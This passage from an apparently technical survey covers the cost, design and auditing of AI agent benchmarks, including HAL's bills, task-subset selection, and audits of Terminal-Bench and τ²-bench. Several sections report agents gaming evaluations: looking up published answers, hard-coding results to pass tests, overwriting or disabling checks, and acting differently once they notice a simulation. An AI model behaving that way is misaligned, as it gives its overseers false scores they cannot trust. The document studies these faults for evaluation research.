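| τ-bench airline | a database and a simulated customer | 50 | \$0.44 | \$22 | \$180 |
| USACO | programming-contest problems | 307 | \$0.18 | \$56 | \$276 |

Ndzomga puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at roughly \$800, but gives prices for only seven of them. The medians for those seven add up to \$790, which is only a rough guide because the set of agents tested differs between benchmarks.

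The airline test is the only one of the seven with a simulated customer whose answers vary from run to run, yet it has the second-lowest cost per task. The \$0.44 may or may not include the model that plays the customer. If it doesn't, and the customer accounts for 38% of the total, as it did on the retail tasks in 2024, the full cost is about \$0.71, still lower than every benchmark except USACO. SWE-bench costs the most, although terminal commands usually have the same effect every time. The difference is probably due to length, since an airline conversation consists of short messages and small database records, while a software repair fills the agent's history with long files and test results.

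Costs vary even more within a benchmark than between benchmarks. The median costs per task differ by a factor of 18, but on SWE-bench alone the cost per task ranged from \$0.08 to \$32.00, a factor of 400. Much of this range comes from differences in model prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost \$15 per million input tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost \$0.10. The scaffold was the main reason that costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33 in Exgentic, a \$22,000 comparison of agent configurations described in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

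The figures in the table will also go out of date quickly, since model prices change (OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release). The SWE-bench figures are probably too high, because one of the two scaffolds reuses cached text, which HAL counted at full price although providers charge less for it. Even with the discount, rereading cached text can make up much of the cost. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) cites a study of agent logs in which cached text accounted for about 59.5% of the estimated cost, which fits the earlier calculation for closed loops.

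The price of an episode also depends on when the tester stops the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. It later ran frontier models with large budgets on other tasks, including software engineering and mathematics, and found that tests with fixed budgets can understate their abilities there too. An episode may therefore have a low cost only because the tester stopped the agent early.

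HAL's bills cover the number of tasks ($N$) and the price of an episode ($c$) in the cost model $N \times k \times L \times c$. They leave out most of what nondeterminism and multi-agent environments would add, because most have only one run per task ($k = 1$) and none of the seven benchmarks pairs the agent with different line-ups of other agents ($L = 1$). Suppose a tester wants to compare two agents on the 50 airline tasks with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the within-task variance is again 0.09, each agent needs 16 runs per task. At HAL's prices, this would cost about \$350 for an agent of median cost and \$2,900 for Claude Opus 4.1.

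### Labour, machines and wasted episodes

Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. HAL's common interface cut that to hours, but the HAL team still left out cybersecurity, one of the five areas it had wanted to cover, because the benchmarks were too hard to integrate.

Running the episodes one after another would have taken weeks. The team built software to spread them over hundreds of virtual machines, which reduced the time to hours but made the timings unreliable. When hundreds of agents call the same model at once, some have to wait, so their recorded times include delays unrelated to the agent's speed.

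Much of the remaining labour had little to do with the environments. One provider replaced the model behind an unchanged name, so results from before and after the switch weren't comparable. OpenAI removed a setting from its newer models that many scaffolds relied on. A bug in the logging software took months to fix. Some agents stopped without an error message when they exceeded a provider's rate limit, and the harness graded them as wrong. The \$40,000 excludes the staff time spent on these problems.

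The team also used Docent, a tool in which language models search agent logs for specified behaviour, to examine 1,634 episodes from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench. In roughly 40% of the failed episodes, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable software package. The obstacles may have caused far fewer failures than that, because an agent can run into one and then fail for another reason. To measure how many failures they caused, the team would have had to save the environment at each obstacle, remove the obstacle and continue from there, which it couldn't afford.

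Other episodes ran smoothly but produced misleading scores. In eight cases on AssistantBench, where agents search the live web, an agent found the benchmark's published answers instead of working them out. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. Live access therefore makes an evaluation more expensive to validate as well as to run, since the tester has to check where a correct answer came from.

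The logs also showed failures that were worse than their scores indicated. Some agents booked a flight with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that gives 0 for every failure scores this the same as doing nothing, though only using the wrong card would harm a customer. On AssistantBench, some failures came from conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the agent couldn't find the answer, but the scaffold's were to return some text and set a separate flag. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the verifier marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

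The most expensive problem was in the airline tasks, where a scaffold in the benchmark's official repository shows the agent a few worked examples, some of them from the test itself. The team noticed this only after spending \$1,000 on runs with the scaffold, and had to discard them all. Reading the logs of a few trial episodes first might have saved most of the money.

### Testing on fewer tasks

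Since the bill is proportional to the number of tasks, one way to reduce it is to leave out the tasks that reveal least about which agent is better. If every agent passes a task or every agent fails it, the task doesn't help to rank them. Ndzomga takes a measure of this from item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. In its simplest model, a task that an agent passes with probability $p$ provides this much information about the agent's ability:

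$$I = p(1-p)$$

The variance $p(1-p)$ is greatest, at 0.25, when the pass rate $p$ is 0.5. It is 0.21 when $p$ is 0.3 or 0.7, and 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. The rule is to run new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. That keeps 28 of the 50 airline tasks and 93 of the 307 USACO tasks. For the six HAL benchmarks where the rule works and costs are available, it would save about \$447 of a \$723 bill. This estimate assumes that the omitted tasks cost as much as the others, although hard tasks may well take longer.

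To test the rule, Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, chose tasks using the other agents' results, and compared the rankings on those tasks with the rankings on the full benchmark. The rank correlation averaged 0.95. It was 0.93 when Ndzomga left out every agent with a particular scaffold, and 0.95 when earlier agents' results determined the tasks for later ones. Random subsets of the same size often did nearly as well, but some could do much worse. On Online Mind2Web, the worst random subset had a correlation of 0.54, while the rule averaged 0.92.

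These correlations are somewhat flattering, because the subset's results are also part of the full score. Suppose that all the agents were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. If every task varied by the same amount, the scores on $k$ of $N$ tasks would still have a correlation with the full scores of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}$$

For 28 of the 50 airline tasks, that is 0.75. The reported correlations for these tasks are higher, about 0.95 to 0.97, so the subset does contain information about the agents. But a fairer test would compare subset scores from one set of runs with full scores from another. Ndzomga also studied Terminal-Bench, which has five attempts per task and would allow this comparison.

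Reduced tests predict agents' rankings much better than their actual scores. When the scaffold was new, even the best selection method for each benchmark explained only 65% of the variation in full-test scores, compared with 90% when one agent was left out at a time. A reduced test can therefore suggest which of two agents is better, but it shouldn't replace the full test for measuring how often an agent succeeds.

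The rule needs full results from five to ten agents to start, and from about fifteen for a stable choice of tasks. It failed on SciCode, where only 4 of 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. It also doesn't account for what the tasks test. If agents nearly always obey the airline's ban on changing basic economy tickets, the rule could remove every task about that ban, and a new agent that broke the ban would lose no points. A tester can avoid this by keeping a few tasks of every important kind.

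*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate method on OSWorld, a benchmark where agents operate a desktop computer. They looked for a small set of tasks with the same mix of success patterns as the full set. The 50 tasks they chose from 295 took 15% of the full running time and predicted the scores of agents not used in the selection with an average error of 2.2 points. But the error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51, so the lower error with 50 was probably luck. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, they needed 52 of the 63 tasks to preserve the ranking.

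### How much of the time the environment takes

Yang and colleagues divided the running time in existing logs between the agent's model and the environment. The environment took about 34% of the time on WebArena and 41% on τ²-Bench. On AIME, a set of mathematics problems without an environment, the model took nearly all of it. If the environment takes a share $s$ of the time, an instant environment would make the test faster by a factor of

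$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

which is about 1.5 for WebArena and 1.7 for τ²-Bench. The shares aren't fixed properties of the environments, because a slower agent would reduce them. The 41% comes from runs where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, so most of that "environment" time probably went to a second language model.

AgentCE-Bench uses stored files instead of a running environment. Each of its 324 tasks is a partly completed timetable or plan with 35 cells. The agent must fill up to 21 empty cells, choosing from 25 candidates for each. It can search the candidates by attribute, such as courses below a certain price, and check whether a choice breaks a rule. Some candidates are decoys that fit their own cell but make it impossible to satisfy a rule for the whole plan, such as a limit on total cost. The designers can lengthen a task by emptying more cells and make it harder by adding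 more decoys.

The result is still partially observable, since the agent has to search for information, and closed-loop, since it can revise its choices. It is also deterministic and has a single agent. This makes it easy to reset and copy, but the agent never has to question a customer, cope with a slow website or avoid an action that it can't undo. The six subject areas, which include travel and meal planning, all use the same kind of puzzle, so similar scores across them don't show that an agent can handle different kinds of work. Even with the environment's delays removed, the running time still varies by model. On eight H200 GPUs, the full set took 2 hours with a small Qwen model and 28 hours with MiroThinker-mini.

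### Four benchmarks and their bottlenecks

The time that an environment takes within an episode is only part of the delay, because the tester also has to prepare and reset it. Lacoste and colleagues compare the hosting needs of four well-known benchmarks, each of which has a different bottleneck:

| Benchmark | What the tester hosts | Main bottleneck | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | a group of websites on a virtual machine | slow resets, and tasks that have to run in sequence | tasks share the websites' state |
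| SWE-bench | a separate container for each task | downloading and building containers overloads the disk | each task needs its own version of the software |
| OSWorld | a virtual machine with a saved snapshot for each task | more than 20 GB of memory per agent, and heavy disk use at each reset | the state includes a whole operating system |
| GAIA | only files, since testers supply their own search and reading tools | search quotas and the cost of model calls | the environment includes the live internet |

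WebArena's bottleneck is the hardest to remove by adding machines. If two agents share a website and one changes a product page while the other is reading it, the second agent's result depends on the first, which accidentally turns a single-agent test into a multi-agent one. If each of 300 tasks takes five minutes, running them in sequence takes 25 hours, while running 50 at a time takes half an hour. To keep those 50 agents from affecting each other, the tester would need 50 copies of the websites.

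SWE-bench and OSWorld keep their tasks separate, so adding machines speeds up an evaluation. However, running fifty OSWorld agents at once takes at least a terabyte of memory in total. GAIA needs hardly any hosting, but the tester can't reset the internet or buy unlimited access to a search engine.

WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA have the same values for observability and number of agents in the tables by Li and colleagues, but they need very different machines. A tester could better predict hosting costs by knowing which parts of the state the tasks share, how large a snapshot is and whether the environment depends on outside services.

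Testers can judge quite consistently whether a task depends on outside services. Aggarwal and colleagues had three people decide independently which of OSWorld's 369 tasks required the agent to use live public services. They agreed on 362, with a kappa of 0.96, and the team kept only the 295 tasks that all three accepted. Removing live access therefore eliminated a fifth of the benchmark, including tasks that people may well want agents to do.

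### Why the records don't give a price for each attribute

HAL's benchmarks differ in subject, length, observability, randomness and scaffold all at once, and seven median costs are far too few to separate the effects of these differences. Most environments have no cost records. More data of this kind wouldn't help much if the same features kept occurring together, for example if nearly every test on live websites also involved long tasks and large screenshots.

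The desktop tests by Aggarwal and colleagues show how much costs can vary even when the main attributes hardly change. The agents in all four benchmarks see screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard on similar virtual machines. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting:

| Benchmark | Average score | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 90.8% | 90 seconds | \$0.53 |
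| MyPCBench | 89.9% | 514 seconds | \$4.57 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 68.2% | 904 seconds | \$6.34 |
| CUA-World | 90.3% | 807 seconds | \$9.29 |

The cost per task varies by a factor of 17. OSWorld 2.0 takes 7 times as many steps as OSWorld and costs 12 times as much, as one would expect if each step includes the cost of rereading a growing history. Estimating how an environment attribute affects cost would therefore require comparing tasks of similar length.

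A cost comparison would also have to use the same agent and settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld for only \$0.11 per task, but it scored 35.3% on OSWorld 2.0 at the same setting. Reducing reasoning doesn't always save money. An older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, cost \$1.40 per task at its low setting and \$0.59 at its medium one, because with less reasoning it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

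Aggarwal and colleagues count only the cost of the agent's model calls. They leave out the virtual machines, the setup and any language model that grades the result, so their figures can't show what a more elaborate environment costs to host or verify.

### Two experiments that come close

In the same study, two experiments kept the tasks and the model fixed and changed how the agent interacted with the desktop. The first is close to a test of loop type. GPT-6 Astra normally sends several actions together, such as clicking on a field, typing a word and pressing Enter, and sees the result only afterwards. For those few actions it works in an open loop. At its highest reasoning setting, it averaged 2.8 actions per batch. Aggarwal and colleagues then made it look at a new screenshot after every action:

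| | Several actions per screenshot | One action per screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Time per task | 127 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Tokens generated per task | 2,060 | 2,559 |

Giving the agent feedback after every action took 44% more time and did not improve the score. But the model normally chooses when to skip a screenshot, presumably when it is safe to do so, so the experiment measures the time added by feedback the agent didn't need. A fully open loop would also remove the useful feedback. The score was also already too high for extra feedback to improve it much.

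Kimi K3 gave less consistent results in a similar comparison. At its maximum reasoning setting, batching reduced the time per task from 606 to 444 seconds, but at the next setting down it increased the time from 305 to 358 seconds. The restriction on batching was looser in this comparison, since Kimi could still put several actions into one block of code.

The second experiment effectively changed the environment from static to dynamic. Standard desktop tests wait about two seconds after each action before taking a screenshot, which usually gives the program time to respond. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the wait and sped up the rest of the connection, so screenshots arrived within 28 milliseconds. The screen could now change while the agent was deciding on its next action. In one case the agent opened a "Save As" window, but the window was missing from the screenshot it received. The agent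 saw the window only when it asked for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

Averaged over five runs of the 50 tasks, the environment's own processing time fell from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task. But the total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, because the agent took 40% more steps and requested more pauses. The model cost rose 71%, from \$0.53 to \$0.91 per task, while the score stayed about the same. An agent with more practice at choosing its own pauses might avoid much of the extra cost. For current agents, though, a short fixed wait can make a desktop test faster and cheaper, and testers should report its length because it affects the cost.

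## Audits and case reports of environments that measured the wrong thing

A score means little until somebody has validated the environment that produced it. Validation requires evidence that a capable agent can solve each task, that the verifier accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones, that a reset fully restores the starting state, and that an agent can't pass by taking a shortcut.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

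Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned these requirements into a checklist that separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability under test. An airline task that asks for a flight on a past date lacks task validity, because even a skilled agent can't complete it. Outcome validity means that the verifier reports success if and only if the agent completed the task, so a test whose verifier rejects a correct booking lacks it.

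For task validity, designers should specify the version of every tool, watch for outages and rate limits, clear any data from the previous episode, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment at release. They should also check the answer key, write a program that solves each task automatically, and investigate odd results in trial runs, such as an agent that passes only the hard tasks. Old data can be hard to clear. KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

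The checks for outcome validity depend on what the verifier compares. If it compares databases, as in the airline test, the answer key should cover every final state that a correct agent could reach. The verifier should also detect changes that the agent shouldn't have made, and the correct state should be hard to reach by accident.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in what they reported. These are some of the errors they measured:

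| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | an agent that does nothing passes when the right response is to refuse | up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | agents can overwrite the tests that score them | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | the tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | loose text matching, and a model judge that nobody had validated | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
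| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

Some of these figures are worst cases. An agent that tries to solve every airline task gains less than 38 points from the fault. In OSWorld, the changes broke 13 of 46 Chrome tasks (28%), so an agent would lose 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all 13. Even so, the 38% that an agent gets on the airline tasks for doing nothing would beat four of the 13 agents on Princeton's leaderboard for the full set of 50, *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

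Later benchmarks have used the checklist during construction. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), where agents try to improve on published scientific models, ran a pilot that exposed shortcuts, then closed them by hiding the test data and having a separate agent do the scoring. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for software with mathematical proofs of correctness, has an unusually strong check on whether tasks are solvable. An agent can submit a machine-checked proof that no program meets the requirements, or that the reference solution breaks them. Most environments don't allow such proofs, so their designers have to rely on a reference solution that passes.

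### Testing a verifier with known answers

A passing reference solution shows that the verifier accepts one correct result. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made several attempts of known quality for each of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. Besides the reference solution, they tried doing nothing and tried near-misses that left out one step or changed one value slightly, all of which should fail. They also tried equivalents that added something harmless, such as an extra look-up, which should pass.

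The verifier judged every attempt correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it rejected only 53% of a task's near-misses. The remaining 24 are all airline tasks whose reference solution doesn't change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On 23 of these, doing nothing earned full marks.

No verifier rejected an equivalent solution, but an extra look-up only mildly tests whether a verifier accepts other solutions. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 case was a harder test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the agent planned to upgrade a basic economy ticket to a better cabin, which the policy allows, and then change the flights. The correct outcome in the answer key was a refusal, so an agent that did nothing might well have passed.

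These two faults need different fixes. The answer key could list the upgraded booking as a second correct state. But a database check cannot distinguish a polite, accurate refusal from silence, so for refusals the verifier must also check the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues treat the database as correct when it conflicts with the conversation. In one banking task, they removed the call that records the customer's identity check. The customer still gave her date of birth and address, and the agent's final application was the same. A verifier written by a coding agent accepted this version based on the dialogue, but the official verifier detected the missing record.

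Reading conversations usually requires a language model, which makes its own errors. MCP-Atlas uses one model judge for all its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the same answers twice at temperature 0, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

The most useful evidence on what repairs do to scores comes from Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose designers had used human reviewers, language models and deliberate attempts to cheat before releasing it. Within months, users had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, some with more than one kind:

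| Defect | Tasks | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and verifier disagree | 16 | the verifier enforces a requirement that the instructions don't mention |
| Drift | 12 | software packages, web pages or online services changed after release |
| Environment | 8 | the task allows too little memory or time, even for a correct solution |

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old version and the repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of these five at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards, mostly because the old verifiers rejected valid work. If pass rates on the 61 unrepaired tasks stayed the same, the average score rose by about 4 points, and these five tasks contributed more than 3 of them.

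Ten of the repaired tasks became harder to pass. In one of them, a faulty build had left the verifier without the correct answer, so it accepted work that the repaired verifier rejects.

The ranking hardly changed between the two versions. The rank correlation was 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. By the formula used earlier for substitute environments, that implies about 9% of agent pairs changed order, some possibly by chance.

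A simple model shows why rankings can survive a bad verifier. Suppose that the verifier wrongly accepts a share $\alpha$ of failures and wrongly rejects a share $\beta$ of successes. An agent that truly succeeds at a rate $p$ then scores

$$\alpha(1-p) + (1-\beta)p = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every agent and sum to less than 1, a better agent still gets a higher score, but the differences between agents shrink. With both at 10%, agents that truly succeed 50% and 60% of the time score 50% and 58%. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 1.6 times as many episodes, so poor validation also makes a benchmark more expensive to run.

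Real faults don't affect all agents equally. After 28 tasks were repaired, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted and rose three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, perhaps because 19 of the repaired tasks were hard ones that they rarely solved anyway. The old version was probably good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but the repairs might reverse the order of two close agents.

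The faults also wasted money. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Buchanan and colleagues report that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts on the changed tasks went to work that is classed as solvable in the repaired version.

### Time limits and version numbers

Even on the repaired version, more than half of all failed attempts ended because time ran out. OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold, by about 20 points with GPT-5.4 and about 30 with GPT-5.4 mini. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time, the gap closed with GPT-5.4 and fell to about 5 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The standard test had mostly measured how fast the scaffolds were. A tester may want to measure speed, but a single score doesn't show that this is what the test measured.

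Terminal-Bench 4.0 deals with this problem by giving every task a limit of eight hours, which the best models rarely reach. Its maintainers followed the method from Anthropic's memory experiment, running the tasks with generous resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. They also fixed 19 tasks from version 3.0 and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two made models refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

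The new version numbers show how much of an old result testers can keep. If the first number changes, they have to run the agents again because the tasks or resources have changed. If only the second changes, they can regrade saved runs with the new verifier. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid. By this rule, version 2.1 should have had a new first number, since its repairs changed instructions, memory and time limits.

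Maintenance by one group also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark works elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried to use 66 tasks from version 4.0 on their own system. The reference solution failed the tests on 22 tasks and produced no verdict on 10, and one environment didn't build. They blame their set-up rather than the benchmark, but anyone reusing the tasks could run into the same problems. Among the remaining 33 tasks, they found six whose tests accepted a defective result.

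Separate groups may also repair the same task differently. The company Z.ai had earlier published its own corrected copy of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where the instructions and the verifier didn't match, Z.ai usually added the missing requirement to the instructions, which can reveal part of the solution. The official repair more often changed the verifier to accept any correct solution. Z.ai also adapted the environments to Claude Code, and that alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Because of these differences, scores from the two repaired copies aren't comparable.

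### What it costs to find the faults

Human review is expensive and still misses faults. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, and the project discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, an audit found that 26 of the 500 selected tasks had tests that accepted incorrect fixes.

Language models can now do some of this work. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used models to look for contradictions among each task's instructions, reference solution, verifier and environment. In ScienceAgentBench, one task's instructions named a different data file from the one in the reference solution. Another task's instructions asked for chemical formulas, but its verifier checked for drug names. Human reviewers had missed both. ScienceAgentBench's designers confirmed 12 such defects. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models cost less than \$15.

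The low price doesn't apply to every environment. Tu and colleagues exclude open-ended conversations, interactive tasks whose results can't be checked in a repeatable way, and agents whose actions have irreversible effects outside the test. These are often the environments that most need an audit. A model can audit only part of a customer-service test with a fixed database and a simulated customer, since it can compare the policy with the answer key but can't predict everything the customer might say.

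People also have to check the findings. Measured against the final list of repairs, the automated workflow used on Terminal-Bench 2.0 found 20 of the 28 defective tasks (71.4% recall) and raised 15 false alarms (57.1% precision). These figures may overstate its accuracy, since the workflow helped to produce the list.

In a second audit, the workflow examined 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks ported from other benchmarks, and reviewers checked all 34 by hand. They confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 warnings and found at least three defective tasks it had missed, one of them because its grading was random. At least 15 of the 34 tasks were therefore defective, though the sample is small and the ports were still unfinished.

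Drift is easier to detect because all 12 cases of it in Terminal-Bench broke the reference solution, so rerunning that solution revealed them. Rerunning it misses any change that blocks a different correct solution but not the reference. The frozen environments that Ding and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

### Lookups and gamed verifiers

An agent can also pass without doing the intended work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, used a language model to search its past transcripts for such cases, and people then checked the successful ones. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results in late 2025, divide the cases into solution contamination, where an agent obtains information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the verifier without doing what the task intended.

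Access to the internet was a common cause of contamination. Many cybersecurity and programming tasks come from old competitions or from bugs that have since been fixed, so their solutions are online, and some agents found and used them. A closed environment can also contain the answer by mistake, and CAISI found an answer in one of its own configuration files. The gaming cases included agents that disabled a check in the software and agents that produced the effect the verifier tested for without using the intended method.

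The share of transcripts with a successful cheat ranged from 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The percentages are lower bounds, because the search can miss cases. They also aren't failure rates for the environments, since CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, with different models and different numbers of attempts. Only the newer and more capable models found solutions online in the cybersecurity competitions, so a rate measured on older agents could be much too low for newer ones.

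Most case reports give even less information about how common faults are. They describe a fault that somebody noticed, without counting the tasks or transcripts that would have shown it if present. HAL's log reviews, which identified agents that found a benchmark's published answers, are a partial exception, but they cover only a few benchmarks.

### The third joint testing exercise

In 2025, government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested agents together to compare their methods. The nine participants included Singapore, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. This was the network's third joint exercise, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands.

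Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but led the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. Two other models judged the transcripts, and human annotators also labelled them.

Two automated judges often disagreed with human annotators about whether an agent had behaved safely, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results. The disagreement rate averaged about 23% for one judge, ranging from 15% to 36% across languages, and about 28% for the other, ranging from 23% to 41%. It was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. The judges were usually too lenient, for instance when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask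 a question. Not every disagreement was the judge's error, because annotators also differed over ambiguous cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor.

The pass rates mixed safety with competence. An agent failed some harmless tasks if it couldn't operate the tools, and about 30% of the harmless English tasks went wrong in execution. An agent that used tools poorly could therefore look unsafe, or look safe on a malicious task because it failed to carry out the harm.

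The tools were another source of error. Some of the original benchmarks used a language model to invent each tool's output, which is flexible but gives different outputs on different runs. The team replaced these with hand-written tools so that every agent and language would face the same conditions. This made the environment deterministic but less realistic, because some of the new tools were too simple. For example, a simulated search of GitHub, a website for sharing code, didn't accept a common form of query that agents kept using.

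Some agents noticed they were in a simulation. One generated false personal data and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases in English for one agent and five for the other, but didn't count cases in the other languages. Unrealistic tools explain many of the cases, but not all. An agent that treats a task as pretend may do things it would refuse to do for a real customer, so a low safety score could be as misleading as a high one. Seven cases are too few to show how often this happens.

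The UK led the cybersecurity strand, in which three of the bodies ran two models on the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks. They ran each task ten times and varied settings such as temperature, tools and token limits. The models ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

### Mistakes by simulated users

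A simulated customer can spoil a test even if the database and the answer key are perfect. For *τ²-Bench*, two people reviewed each of a sample of conversations and marked the customer's mistakes:

| Tasks | Conversations with a mistake | With a mistake that prevented success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Phone support | 16% | 6% |

The customer probably made fewer mistakes in the phone-support tasks because her tools there limit what she can do and report. With 100 airline and 50 phone-support conversations, the difference in mistakes overall is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in serious mistakes could be due to chance.

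Mistakes can also help the agent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, has a separate category for customers who make a task too easy, for example by revealing information they should have withheld. Helpful and harmful mistakes may partly cancel out in the average score while making individual results less reliable.

The simulated customer's instructions may even affect which agent scores higher. *J-tau* compares its retail tasks with those of another Japanese version, whose simulated customer has a different prompt and caused fewer failures. On *J-tau*, gpt-oss-120b scored 76% and Kimi-K3 scored 49%, but on the other version Kimi-K3 led 69% to 63%. The versions also adapt the tasks to Japanese differently, which could account for some of the difference in scores.

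Some simulated users are more reliable. Two annotators gave the one in *VitaBench* (2025) an average of 9.48 out of 10 for following its instructions in 100 conversations. This score isn't directly comparable with the error rates above, because a high average could still include a few conversations with a serious mistake.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real people, which neither kind of figure does. People played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. Some of those tasks have faulty answer keys, but the faults are the same for both kinds of customer.

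### Failures by attribute

Most of these failures fit a particular attribute of the environment or the test:

| Attribute | Typical failure | Evidence | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live access | tasks break when packages or websites change | counted: 12 of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 13 of 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld | rerun the reference solution regularly |
| Live access | agents look up the answers | lower bounds from CAISI, and individual cases | limit access and read transcripts |
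| Partial observability | the agent's account doesn't match the hidden state | individual cases | compare the final state with the starting state |
| Several valid routes | the verifier rejects correct work | counted in Terminal-Bench, one case for Claude Opus 4.5 | try correct solutions that differ from the reference |
| Simulated user | the customer breaks her instructions | counted in three sets of τ²-bench tasks | read a sample of conversations, including successful ones |
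| Simulated tools | agents notice the simulation or trip over missing features | individual cases | copy the behaviour of the real tools |

Having several valid routes, which isn't one of the four main attributes, matters more in closed-loop online tests because the agent chooses its own path. Other faults, such as a wrong answer key or a reset that leaves old data behind, have little to do with the attributes and can spoil any environment.

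### Whether combinations cause new failures

Some failures require two conditions at once. A customer who reveals a secret makes the task easier only if the agent couldn't already see the secret, so this failure requires both partial observability and another party. A customer who chooses a payment method at random causes trouble only if the verifier accepts only one final database state. An agent can look up an answer only if it has an open connection and the solution has been published.

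That these failures can happen follows from how the tests work, but nobody has measured whether combinations make faults more common than the separate attributes would lead one to expect. Such a study would audit four versions of the same environment: one with neither attribute, one with each alone, and one with both. If $f$ is the share of faulty tasks in each version, the extra effect of the combination is

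$$f_{AB} - f_A - f_B + f_0$$

None of the audits described here includes all four versions. In the phone-support tasks in τ²-Bench, giving the customer tools was associated with fewer mistakes, which is evidence against a simple rule that more attributes mean more faults.

The confirmed faults in Zhang and colleagues' audit don't support such a rule either. In 57 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks (39%), the verifier missed at least one wrong attempt. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with no simulated customer, 36 of 106 verifiers (34%) gave full marks to a reference solution with a piece missing. These similar percentages don't show that the verifiers are equally good, because the wrong attempts weren't equally hard to detect in the two benchmarks.

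## Shared interfaces, registries and how teams evaluate deployed agents

Repairing an environment is most useful when many other people can run the repaired version, but they usually have to write code to connect it to their own agent and harness. Several groups are trying to remove that step with a common interface.

### From N × M connectors to N + M

A connector starts the environment, passes observations to the agent, turns the agent's output into actions and collects the score. If every benchmark has its own conventions, $N$ benchmarks and $M$ agents need $N \times M$ connectors. With a common interface, each benchmark needs one wrapper and each agent needs one client, so the total falls to $N + M$. The saving is

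$$NM - (N + M) = (N-1)(M-1) - 1$$

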